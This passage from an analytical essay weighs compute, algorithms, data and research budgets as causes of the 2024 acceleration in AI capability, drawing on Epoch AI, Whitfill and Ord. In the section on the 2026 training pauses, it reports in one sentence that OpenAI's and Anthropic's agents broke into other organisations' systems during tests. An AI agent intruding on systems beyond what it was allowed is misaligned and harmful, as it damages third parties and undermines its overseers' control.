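The other endpoint is also questionable. Llama 2 70B had the best score in the data for the first period, but GPT-4 was already out and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 26 times as much as Llama 2 70B. Compute grew 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 by the published figures, but about ninefold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 if the lower figure for GPT-4.5 is right.

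The developer effects that matter most at the frontier are very imprecise. OpenAI's estimated efficiency is about 10 times that of small developers, Anthropic's 9 times and xAI's 13 times. The range within one standard error of OpenAI's estimate is 1.4x to 79x, and none of the three effects is statistically distinguishable from zero. The regression therefore can't show whether OpenAI's methods were better than Anthropic's, or how much of either company's success came from its methods.

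The sample also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the team had no data on the compute such models use when answering. Including them reduced the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress, though scale remained the largest factor. Their omission is a serious gap in explaining the 2024 acceleration, because reasoning models are among the main candidates for its cause. The team did test whether the slope on compute rose over time, as it would if new methods made compute more productive. The estimate rose from 0.64 to about 0.80, but with standard errors near 0.2, the rise could easily be due to chance.

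### Pairs of laboratories

Comparing two named laboratories avoids the need for a regression, but any single pair can mislead.

The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, apparently with less training compute. Epoch AI's essay on software progress explains how this could happen even if DeepSeek's methods were not much better than its rivals' and money still matters. If methods improve 10x a year across the field, four months of progress halves the compute needed to match an existing model, and at 3x a year it saves about 30%. Distillation could have saved more, although the essay notes researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation does not fully explain how Chinese companies are catching up.

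How much DeepSeek saved is unknown, because OpenAI has not disclosed o1's training compute and Epoch AI doesn't give an estimate. DeepSeek doesn't appear unusually efficient in the regression on 809 models. Its 2.3x advantage over small developers was the smallest among the ten major developers, although that result excludes reasoning models.

The earlier comparison of OpenAI's GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4 seemed to show a gain of more than 200 million-fold a year. It assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, so that any difference in efficiency must come from the passage of time. Anson Ho admits in the essay that he made this assumption in one of his papers.

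A more sensible calculation splits the fivefold gap in training compute into two parts. At a growth rate of 10x a year, the month between the two releases accounts for a factor of 1.2. The remaining factor of about 4 reflects differences between the two laboratories and the two models. A factor of 4 is unremarkable when models from the same developer differ by 41x.

Comparing Grok 4 with GPT-5 also gives opposite impressions of how much spending matters, depending on which budgets are compared. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train. xAI spent far more than OpenAI on the final training run and got no clear lead. But according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on research compute was on track to reach about $9 billion that year, and much of it went on the experiments behind GPT-5's training methods. OpenAI may well have had the larger total budget and spent it on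 something other than a bigger final run.

xAI is also an example of a laboratory whose spending rose without a matching rise in rank. By Epoch AI's estimates, it went from 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Grok 2 to 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, a 15-fold increase. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same month as Grok 3, after using an estimated 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 14 times less. With equal methods, that much extra compute would be worth about 0.44 units on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, or roughly nine months of frontier progress. Yet Epoch AI counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the best models of its time, so Grok 3 can't have been nine months ahead.

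A laboratory's rank is a poor measure of what its spending achieves, because its rivals are spending more too. If every laboratory triples its budget and they all improve equally, their ranks stay the same, even if the money caused all of the improvement. xAI's extra compute may have kept it competitive, so its rank doesn't show that its money achieved little.

Total compute is a better guide to a laboratory's resources than the size of one run. Epoch AI estimates how much each of five developers was using at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving customers together:

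| Developer | Computing power, in H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 topped the ECI in November 2026. Anthropic was in the top two despite having ranked third in compute a year earlier. This is only weak evidence against the importance of money, because the intervals for Anthropic and Google DeepMind overlap heavily and Anthropic's compute spending was growing faster than OpenAI's. SpaceX had also begun renting out some of its capacity, including to Anthropic and Google, so the order by compute probably changed during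 2026. With only five laboratories, a single swap in the ranking can change the conclusion.

### Why laboratories are not independent

One laboratory's spending improves its rivals' models as well as its own, but comparisons like these treat each laboratory's results as if they depended only on its own budget.

Publication is the most obvious way for knowledge to pass between laboratories. Meta and DeepSeek both build on the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017, and developers everywhere could use the Chinchilla rule once DeepMind had paid for the experiments behind it. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Papers rarely report failed ideas, so a researcher who knows which expensive ones failed can save a new employer the cost of trying them. Distillation passes on part of the benefit of a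 large training run to anyone who can obtain the model's outputs. Rivals can even learn from a product announcement that an approach works. DeepSeek knew that a reasoning model was possible before it released its own, and OpenAI had already paid for much of the search for a working method.

The effect on measurement is easiest to see in a simple model:

score = k × [(1 − s) × log₁₀(own spending) + s × average log₁₀(spending) of all laboratories]

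Suppose every laboratory's score rises by 10 points when all of them spend ten times as much, and 60 percent of the benefit of each laboratory's spending is shared equally among them all. A laboratory that spends ten times as much as a rival then scores 4 points higher. An analyst who compares the two would conclude that a tenfold increase in spending is worth 4 points, which is less than the 10 points gained when all laboratories make that increase. If just one of five laboratories makes it, its score rises by 5.2 points, and each of its rivals gains 1.2 points without spending more.

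Comparing laboratories therefore measures the advantage a laboratory keeps for itself, which can be much smaller than what its spending adds to the field. A speed-up across the field, like the one in 2024, depends on that larger contribution.

The regression on 809 models has this problem too, though it is harder to see. Its date effects absorb any improvement that all laboratories share, so the 7.5x gain appears as progress over time, even if research budgets at a few companies paid for it. The equation's only measure of spending is each model's own training compute. The effects of spending on experiments, staff and data end up in the date, developer and model effects, so a large developer effect is not evidence against spending as a cause.

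Spillovers may also explain some of the developer effects. Mertens and colleagues list high-quality datasets and teacher models, whose outputs smaller models learn from, as possible sources of a developer's advantage. Microsoft's 60.5x may partly reflect its small Phi models, which Epoch AI's essay mentions as an example of the gains from synthetic data. If another company's larger model generated some of that data, Microsoft's total doesn't include the compute used for that model. Microsoft's methods would then look better than they were, because some of the gain attributed to them would have come from the other company's spending.

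How much laboratories learn from one another has probably changed over time. According to Thompson, frontier laboratories have generally kept their training details confidential since about 2023, which should slow the spread of methods through publication. Mertens and colleagues also conclude from their developer effects that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. But DeepSeek approached o1 quickly, which suggests that a secretive laboratory's ideas can still spread fast.

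Spending can also hurt rivals. A laboratory that buys scarce chips leaves fewer for others, and one that hires away a competitor's best researchers slows that competitor. Comparisons between laboratories would then exaggerate what spending adds to the field as a whole. Spillovers that help rivals are probably larger than these harms, but measuring the net effect would require a case where one laboratory's budget changed and its rivals' budgets didn't, and the largest laboratories have mostly raised their budgets together.

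## Confounding, and designs that could establish a cause

Laboratories' budgets have mostly risen together, along with nearly everything else that could improve their models. This makes it hard to rule out confounders, which affect both the supposed cause and the outcome and so distort the apparent link between them. Suppose a farmer spreads the most fertiliser on his best fields. Those fields will yield more, but partly because of their soil. If he spreads the most on his worst fields instead, fertiliser may look useless even though it works. In AI, compute is like the fertiliser, and the quality of a laboratory's methods is like the soil.

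### Inputs that rose together

In the years around the 2024 acceleration, the leading laboratories bought more chips, hired more staff, spent heavily on training data and adopted reinforcement learning for reasoning. Towards the end of the period, they also began using their own models as research assistants. Any of these could have improved their models, and rising budgets paid for most of them. An analyst who compares capability with compute alone will attribute some of the other inputs' effects to compute. A larger budget can also pay for tuning models to benchmarks, which raises their scores without making them more capable.

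The usual remedy is to measure each confounder and include it in the regression, but most of the necessary data are missing. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the public data on each input and found nothing on how much laboratories spend running AI models as researchers, very little on what they spend on data, and little on the training compute of models since 2024.

More than 40% of the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lack any public indication of which chips trained them, according to Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*. Outsiders then have to estimate the compute used in training, and random errors in the estimates make compute look less important than it is. If errors account for half the variance in the compute figures, the fitted effect of compute will be about half its true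 size, and the analysis will attribute the rest to algorithms.

Compute and calendar time are especially hard to separate. Suppose the best score rises by 0.6 units a year, which is about the frontier pace on the scale of Ho and colleagues, and training compute grows exactly 5x a year. Each of these splits would fit the record equally well:

| Gain from multiplying compute by e (k) | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from better methods | Implied algorithmic progress |
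|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 81x a year |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 4x a year |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 1.5x a year |

Confidence intervals don't solve this problem, because they account for chance variation in the sample but not for a missing variable. When Ho and colleagues left out the release date, their 95% interval for algorithmic progress across all models with known compute was 2.6x to 4.8x a year, which excludes their preferred estimate of 6x.

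Real training compute is not perfectly correlated with release date, so researchers can use a regression to choose between the rows of the table. The regression relies on differences in compute between models released at about the same time. But laboratories decided how much compute to use, and they may have based those decisions on how good their algorithms were.

### Whitfill's selection-bias result

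Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out how this affects estimates of algorithmic progress. His example is the scaling-law study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which assumes that methods improve at a steady rate and are equally good at every laboratory in a given year. Under these assumptions, Anthropic's algorithms in 2025 could not have been better than a university group's.

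To keep the algebra simple, he considers only the amount of training data. His equation can be written as

ln(loss) = constant − β × (ln D + q × t + ε)

where D is the amount of training text, t is the date in years, and β is the effect of extra data on loss. The yearly improvement in methods, in logs, is q. The new term, ε, is how much better or worse a laboratory's methods are than the average for that date. The analyst can't observe ε and fits the equation without it.

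The resulting error can be found in three steps:

1. Compare laboratories in the same year. Suppose ε rises by s for each unit increase in ln D. A laboratory with more data then has a lower loss for two reasons, and the fitted slope is β × (1 + s) instead of β.
2. Compare different years. If data grows at a rate g in logs, loss falls by β × (g + q) a year, and the analyst measures this total correctly.
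3. Divide the total by the fitted slope and subtract the growth in data. This gives

measured q = (g + q) / (1 + s) − g

If s is positive, the analyst gives data too much credit and understates algorithmic progress. If s is negative, the analyst overstates it. Whitfill proves this rule for any s above −1, meaning that models with more data still have lower losses than others of the same date. For example, if data grows 3x a year and methods really improve 2x a year:

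| Selection (s) | Methods at a laboratory with ten times the data | Measured improvement in methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8x better | 1.4x a year |
| 0 | The same | 2x a year |
| −0.25 | 1.8x worse | 3.6x a year |

Whitfill thinks dataset size and algorithm quality could be positively or negatively correlated. Laboratories with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because good data engineering and good research tend to go together. But a laboratory with better algorithms may need less data. He imagines Anthropic and xAI competing to release the best model. If Anthropic's algorithms are good enough to win with a modest dataset, it has no reason to pay for a huge one, while xAI has to spend more to keep up.

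He then simulated the bias using the real dataset sizes and release dates from the 2024 study. He set the true rate of progress at 45% a year, measured in logs, which is about 1.6x a year. He ran 1,000 simulations for each level of correlation between a laboratory's data and its hidden advantage. The standard method estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. He says the exact figures shouldn't be taken too seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

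There is also a hint of the bias in real data. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed, which rules out selection, give a β of about 0.37. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Because the calculation of algorithmic progress divides by β, Whitfill tentatively concludes that their study may have overstated that progress by a factor of about nine. Dividing the logarithm of a 3x annual rate by nine gives a rate of only about 1.13x a year.

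Whitfill adds that the two values of β could differ for many reasons besides selection. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data, and errors in the recorded dataset sizes would also reduce the fitted slope. Whitfill's simulation results imply that data in the study grew about 2.6x a year. Under his formula, with growth that fast, selection strong enough to cut β from 0.37 to 0.04 would mean that methods were getting worse every year. Selection therefore can't explain the whole gap, at least in this simplified model, and nine is better read as an extreme case than as an estimate.

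A constant bias changes the estimated rate of progress, but a bias that changes over time can also make progress appear to accelerate. In the table, if s fell from 0 to −0.25, measured progress would rise from 2x to 3.6x a year even though methods were improving no faster than before. Something like this could have happened after GPT-4, when some of the largest training runs, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, did not produce the best models. This would inflate the estimated speed-up in algorithmic progress, but it can't explain the acceleration in the capability scores.

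### Experiments that would separate the causes

The cleanest way to address this confounding is to train models with old methods at new scales. Laboratories rarely do this because it is expensive and the resulting models have little other use. Training a model with GPT-4's methods and ten times its compute would cost about $390 million at the FLOP per dollar assumed earlier for GPT-4.5.

Small runs are affordable, but even improvements expected to help at any scale can fade as models grow. Sanderson and colleagues found a 3.5x gain in their smaller model but a 1.8x gain in their larger one, which had only about twice as many parameters. They also stopped every run after 50,000 steps, although the full-size model needs about 600,000, so some of the gain may come from faster learning early in training.

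Even a perfect set of scaling runs could show only how much a new method improved a model at each scale, not whether researchers would have found the method on a smaller budget.

To establish whether research spending speeds up AI progress, somebody would have to vary research budgets at random. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give their research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experimental compute. If teams with twice the compute made 30% more progress on average than teams with the normal amount, and the difference was too large to be luck, the extra compute would be the cause, because chance decided who got it. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest a cheaper version that uses AI models in place of the extra human staff.

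Such a trial would still have limits. Teams at one company share code and ideas, so the teams with less compute would benefit from the others' discoveries and the measured effect would be too small. A team's progress over a few months is also hard to score. And results from teams within a well-funded laboratory may not hold when a whole field gets more compute.

### An instrument based on local wages

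When researchers can't run an experiment, they sometimes look for an event that changed the supposed cause for unrelated reasons. Economists call such a source of variation an instrument. Suppose a warehouse fire destroys chips on their way to some laboratories and not others. The effect of compute is then

effect = difference in score / difference in compute

where both differences are between the laboratories that lost chips and those that didn't. If the fire halves a laboratory's compute and its next model scores 1.5 points lower, a tenfold increase in compute is worth about 5 points.

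The instrument has to change compute noticeably (relevance) and affect the score only through compute (the exclusion restriction). To separate compute from algorithms, Whitfill suggests looking for something that changes how much compute a laboratory uses without changing the quality of its algorithms. The fire in the example would fail this test if it also led the laboratories to hire more efficiency specialists.

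One study of AI laboratories has tried an instrument, although for a slightly different question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked how easily laboratories can replace research compute with staff. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to measure how much compute per employee rose when wages rose relative to the price of compute. This measure is called the elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means extra staff can largely make up for missing compute, and a value near 0 means they can't.

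They worried about confounding from a general improvement in the productivity of AI research, which could make specialists scarcer and better paid and also let each of them use more compute. Wages and compute per employee would then rise together even if neither affected the other. They used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, because these influence what a laboratory has to pay but probably have little direct effect on how it does research.

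| What staff are combined with | Elasticity, simple regression | Elasticity, with the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest training runs | −0.10 | 0.13 |

The instrument barely changed the results, which is some evidence against serious confounding. But the two rows give opposite answers, and we can't tell from the instrument which model of research is right. If raw compute is what matters, more staff or AI researchers could keep improving algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. If researchers need experiments close to full size, progress would stall without more compute.

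The data are also weak. Laboratories don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute at every laboratory in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second model controls for training compute, which under this assumption is three times research compute, so the regression mostly explains headcount. Local wages are also an imperfect instrument, because AI companies may themselves have pushed up skilled wages in San Francisco. Whitfill and Wu urge caution in interpreting the results, say they are still looking for better instruments, and plan to run randomised trials.

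### Chip export controls

A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that changes conditions for some groups and not others. The best-known candidate in AI is the US restrictions on chip exports to China, introduced in October 2022 and tightened in October 2023 and December 2024. They look at first like a good instrument, because the government cut off a supply of compute for political reasons, not because of how good any laboratory's algorithms were.

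US export controls affected Chinese laboratories' compute unevenly. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) lists several gaps in the controls. Chinese buyers could still get chips that matched American performance after the first rules, some buyers smuggled chips, and slow updates to the rules gave companies time to stockpile. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that the controls have significantly slowed Chinese chipmaking but have not prevented Chinese laboratories from producing highly competitive models. The controls may do more to limit how widely those laboratories can deploy their models. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the chip bans were a bigger problem for the company than money, so the controls probably restricted compute to some extent. But without knowing how much compute each laboratory lost, an analyst can't calculate the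 effect of losing it.

The exclusion restriction is a bigger problem, because the controls also changed how Chinese laboratories do research. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. In written testimony to a US House committee, Chan attributes the focus on efficiency partly to limited compute and capital and partly to Beijing's policy priorities. So Chinese laboratories might have focused somewhat on efficiency even without the controls.

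Restrictions can also damage research directly. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) studied American sanctions on Chinese firms in general and found that they reduced the number and quality of the targeted firms' patents, mainly because the firms collaborated less with American inventors. Firms that were already strong innovators lost less. If the same happened in AI, the controls worsened some methods by cutting off collaborators and improved others by encouraging efficiency. An analyst using the controls as an instrument would attribute the net effect to compute, and couldn't tell whether this overstated or understated compute's importance.

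DeepSeek-V3 needed about one-eleventh as many chip-hours as Llama 3.1-405B, but Sanderson and colleagues warn that the two models also used different chips and differed in several methods at once. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes DeepSeek's success partly to breakthroughs and partly to failures in how the United States first applied export controls. One successful model isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

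The controls may also have affected the data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that they gave Chinese owners a reason to be more secretive about their machines, especially any with smuggled chips. It judges that the effect on its own database was limited, because the number of Chinese systems it added fell in 2021 and 2022 but recovered in 2024.

The controls are more useful for studying the broader question of how one country's chip restrictions affect another country's AI progress. Extra work on efficiency is part of that effect, so it does not need to be removed. The comparison is still difficult because the controls applied to all Chinese laboratories at once, and those laboratories learn from American ones. Nobody appears to have used the controls to estimate how much compute contributes to the capability of frontier models.

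### Late chips and late power

Delays in delivering chips or connecting a data centre to the grid are more like the warehouse fire. A chipmaker's production problem has little to do with the quality of its customers' algorithms, so the exclusion restriction is more plausible than it is for export controls. A late delivery also happens at a specific time, so an analyst could in principle compare laboratories that were waiting for chips with others that were not.

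The effect would probably be too small to detect. If a laboratory's compute grows 5x a year and a delivery is three months late, a model trained on schedule will have about 1.5 times less compute than planned. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, that is a loss of about 0.07 units, or six weeks of frontier progress. Splitting the benchmarks at random often produced larger differences, of 0.12 units. A laboratory can also hide the loss by moving chips from experiments to the final run, or by renting more.

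Exposure to delays isn't random either. A laboratory that plans a huge new site is more likely to run into power problems than one that rents chips in existing buildings, and the two may also differ in ambition, funding and methods. The analyst would also need to know which laboratory was waiting for which delivery, and companies rarely disclose this. No published study appears to use such delays to estimate the effect of compute on capability.

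### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately paused some of their training. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered training with tools for its most capable models.

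An analyst could compare these two companies with laboratories that kept training, before and after the pauses. One problem is that the models' progress helped to cause the pauses. Both companies paused after their own agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, which less capable agents might not have managed. This is reverse causation again, so the laboratories that paused were probably already different from the others.

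The pauses also stopped particular kinds of training, while the companies presumably kept using their chips for other work, so total compute might not have fallen. Staff who would have been improving models may have worked on safeguards instead. If progress slowed, the cause could be less reinforcement learning, less staff time or stricter rules for training.

Like the delivery delays, the August pauses were too short to have a measurable effect. At 14 points a year, the record ECI score rises by only about half a point in two weeks, much less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Progress would have to stop completely for more than four months to open a gap of 5 points. A pause can also delay a release without making the model worse, so the public record could show a slowdown even if capability inside the laboratory kept improving.

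No study appears to have used these pauses to estimate the effect of compute. A pause would be much better evidence if a company had to shut down a large share of its chips for several months for a reason unrelated to its models, such as damage to a power station, while its rivals carried on as before.

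## Rival explanations of the 2024 acceleration

Without a clean experiment, the best way to test explanations of the 2024 acceleration is to compare their predictions with what happened. A real cause should fit the timing of the acceleration, the kinds of task that improved and the laboratories that improved most.

| Explanation | When progress should speed up | Tasks that should gain most | Laboratories that should gain most |
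|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | When laboratories adopt it, publicly from September 2024 | Those with checkable answers | Those that adopt it |
| More compute at answer time | When models can make use of long answers | Those that reward long working | Those with models that can work at length |
| Better data | Gradually | Whatever the new data covers | Those that buy or generate the most |
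| Larger research budgets | Months to years after budgets rise | Most tasks | The biggest spenders, then their imitators |
| AI help with research | After early 2025 | Most tasks | Those with the best coding agents |
| Measurement | When the mix of tests or releases changes | Those the metric covers best | All of them |

### What reasoning training was worth

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much extra pre-training compute would have matched the gain from reasoning training. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models at different levels of compute. The curve implied that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training compute to equal o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across that test and two mathematics benchmarks, the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic models mostly fell between 1x and 100x, with a central value of about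 10x. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on.

The estimate is rough. For Anthropic, it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. It also does not account for other improvements in methods among the models used to fit the curve, which may make the gain from reasoning look too small.

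The ECI allows a broader check. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI score and put its elasticity with respect to training compute at about 6.5. In other words, multiplying compute by e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points. The table applies that rate to pairs of models in Epoch AI's published scores:

| Earlier model | Reasoning model | Gain in ECI points | Equivalent increase in compute |
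|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | o1 | 13.3 | 7.7x |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.5 | 3.2x |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.6 | 2.8x |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 5.7 | 2.4x |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.0 | 1.2x |

All of these gains are below 10x, probably because the ECI includes benchmarks on which reasoning helps less. The pairs also aren't perfectly matched, so some of the difference may come from other changes.

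The pattern across tasks fits the explanation fairly well. Reasoning models did much better on mathematics tests but barely improved on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, or on a creative writing benchmark. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing either. Still, only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no gain, so the benefit wasn't confined to mathematics and code.

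Progress at individual laboratories was slower without long reasoning, but its pace varied a lot. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025 without reasoning training, scored 4 points above Llama 3.1-405B from nine months earlier, a pace of about 6 points a year. Mistral, a French company, improved at about 10 points a year between Mistral Large 2 and Mistral Medium 3, neither of which is a reasoning model. Anthropic gained about 12 points in eight months between the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

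### A fast scale-up from a small base

A one-time gain lifts the trend without making it permanently steeper. For faster growth to continue, reasoning training had to keep improving, and at first laboratories could improve it cheaply by adding compute. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, though this comparison almost certainly covers only the reasoning stage. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1.

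Developers used little compute for reinforcement learning at first. The essay puts DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or $1 million, a fifth of the cost of pre-training its base model. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% of its base model's pre-training compute for this stage, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%, though both had first trained on worked solutions from other reasoning models.

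Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that if reasoning compute kept growing 10x every few months, it would catch up with total training compute, perhaps within a year. Its growth would then fall to the overall rate of about 4x a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too.

xAI seems to have reached that level in July 2025. A chart at the launch of Grok 4 suggested that the company had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, according to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close behind. From there, ten times more reinforcement learning multiplies the total training compute by 5.5, whereas the step from o1 to o3 may have raised it by only about a tenth.

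No public figures show whether reinforcement-learning compute then slowed as forecast, but capability growth did not slow. The record ECI score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Either laboratories kept adding reasoning compute faster than Epoch AI expected, or other improvements made up for the slowdown. Epoch AI had allowed for the second possibility, since better data or algorithms might already have driven most of the progress in reasoning models.

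### Ord's case for compute at answer time

Whenever someone uses a reasoning model, each extra word of its working uses more compute. Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, argues that most of the early gain came from this extra compute ("inference" means running a trained model). He used the same pair of Claude models as Epoch AI and plotted their scores against the length of their answers.

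Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores rose in a nearly straight line as the length of its answers grew on a log scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score lay a little below that line. Ord credited the vertical gap at equal length to reinforcement learning, and the rest of the improvement to answers up to 30 times as long. The first two columns of figures are his, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Longer answers' share | Their Shapley share |
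|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% | 41% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% | 31% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% | 46% |

The last column shows how much the shares depend on which change is counted first. Ord counts reinforcement learning first, at the old answer length. Suppose the older model had not learned to use longer answers and would have gained nothing from them. If longer answers were counted first, they would then add nothing, and reinforcement learning would get the whole gain. Averaging the two orders gives longer answers less than half. The true share is probably between the last two columns, because an ordinary model can make some use of extra length.

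Epoch AI had attributed about half of the gain, measured in equivalent compute, to training and about half to longer answers. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as its predecessor even with extended thinking switched off, so Epoch AI counted some of the gain from longer answers as a gain from training. Ord's comparison at equal length corrects for this.

His second argument is that scaling up reinforcement learning raises scores more slowly than scaling up compute at answer time. OpenAI's charts for o1 show that 100 times more compute at answer time raised its score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, about half the slope on a log scale. Ord concludes that matching a 100-fold increase at answer time takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, so most future gains from this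 approach will require ever more compute per answer.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer answers useful, but finds the 10,000x figure weakly supported because it comes from a few points on OpenAI's charts. In one smaller study, a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope. Laboratories also had little reason to use reinforcement-learning compute efficiently while it was a small share of the total. Extra training also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of compute at answer time would have solved before.

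Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly 5x to 10x a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens (pieces of text) to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. If more compute per answer fully explained the acceleration, matching old scores should not have become so much cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that the price of a given level of performance is falling rapidly, although much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models.

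Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues against counting all extra compute as the cause of better results. A job that takes a person ten hours needs more output than one that takes an hour, so the essay looks at whether the AI's cost has risen as a fraction of what a person would charge. If an AI does a job ten times as long for ten times the money, it has become more capable without becoming worse value. The essay suggests that most progress in 2025 was probably of this kind, but the data it uses to illustrate the argument are invented. The argument applies better to METR's time horizon, which measures longer and longer jobs, than to Ord's benchmarks, where the questions stayed the same.

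Extra compute also has limits when the underlying model is fixed. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds diminishing returns and a plateau after a certain number of tokens. OpenAI's Pro models use more compute on each answer, but GPT-5.5 Pro scores only 3 points above GPT-5.5 on the ECI, and o3-pro scores less than half a point above o3. Even the larger gap equals less than three months of recent progress.

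More compute at answer time clearly raised scores after September 2024, but mainly in combination with the training that taught models to use it. As an explanation of the 2024 acceleration, it has the same timing problem as reasoning training.

### Faster progress before o1-preview

Two of the estimates of the break fall around April 2024, about five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Part of the gap arises because a fitted hinge tends to start early, but that doesn't explain why models without long reasoning were also improving quickly.

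Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models covers two very different years. The record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points in the year to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That gain is nearly twice the average but still below the reasoning models' 14 points a year. If the true scores lay at the least favourable ends of their intervals, it would shrink to 6 points, so a fast second year is likely but not certain.

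One reply is that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks began before anyone sold a reasoning model. OpenAI has reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at programming for a model that answered without long reasoning, and some observers suspected that Anthropic had trained it with reinforcement learning on such tasks. Anthropic has not published enough to confirm this.

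If they were right, Epoch AI's and Ord's estimates of the gain from reinforcement learning are probably too low. Both estimates use Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model without reasoning training, so they leave out any gain it had already received. If they were wrong, Ord's figures make early reinforcement learning a weaker explanation, because it added only 4 to 9 percentage points when answers stayed the same length.

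The other reply is that GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of its rivals. They needed about a year to catch up, so the record did not rise again until early 2024. If so, part of the apparent acceleration is a recovery from an unusually slow year.

### Data, budgets, AI help and measurement

Better data fits the timing of the non-reasoning gains quite well, because it can improve any model at any time. Microsoft's Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters trained partly on synthetic text, scored 131.0 on the ECI in December 2024. Llama 3.1-405B, about 29 times as large, had scored 129.0 in July. This is suggestive evidence that better data helped, but small models trained on synthetic text may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. So little is public about spending on better data that nobody can check whether it rose in time to explain the gains.

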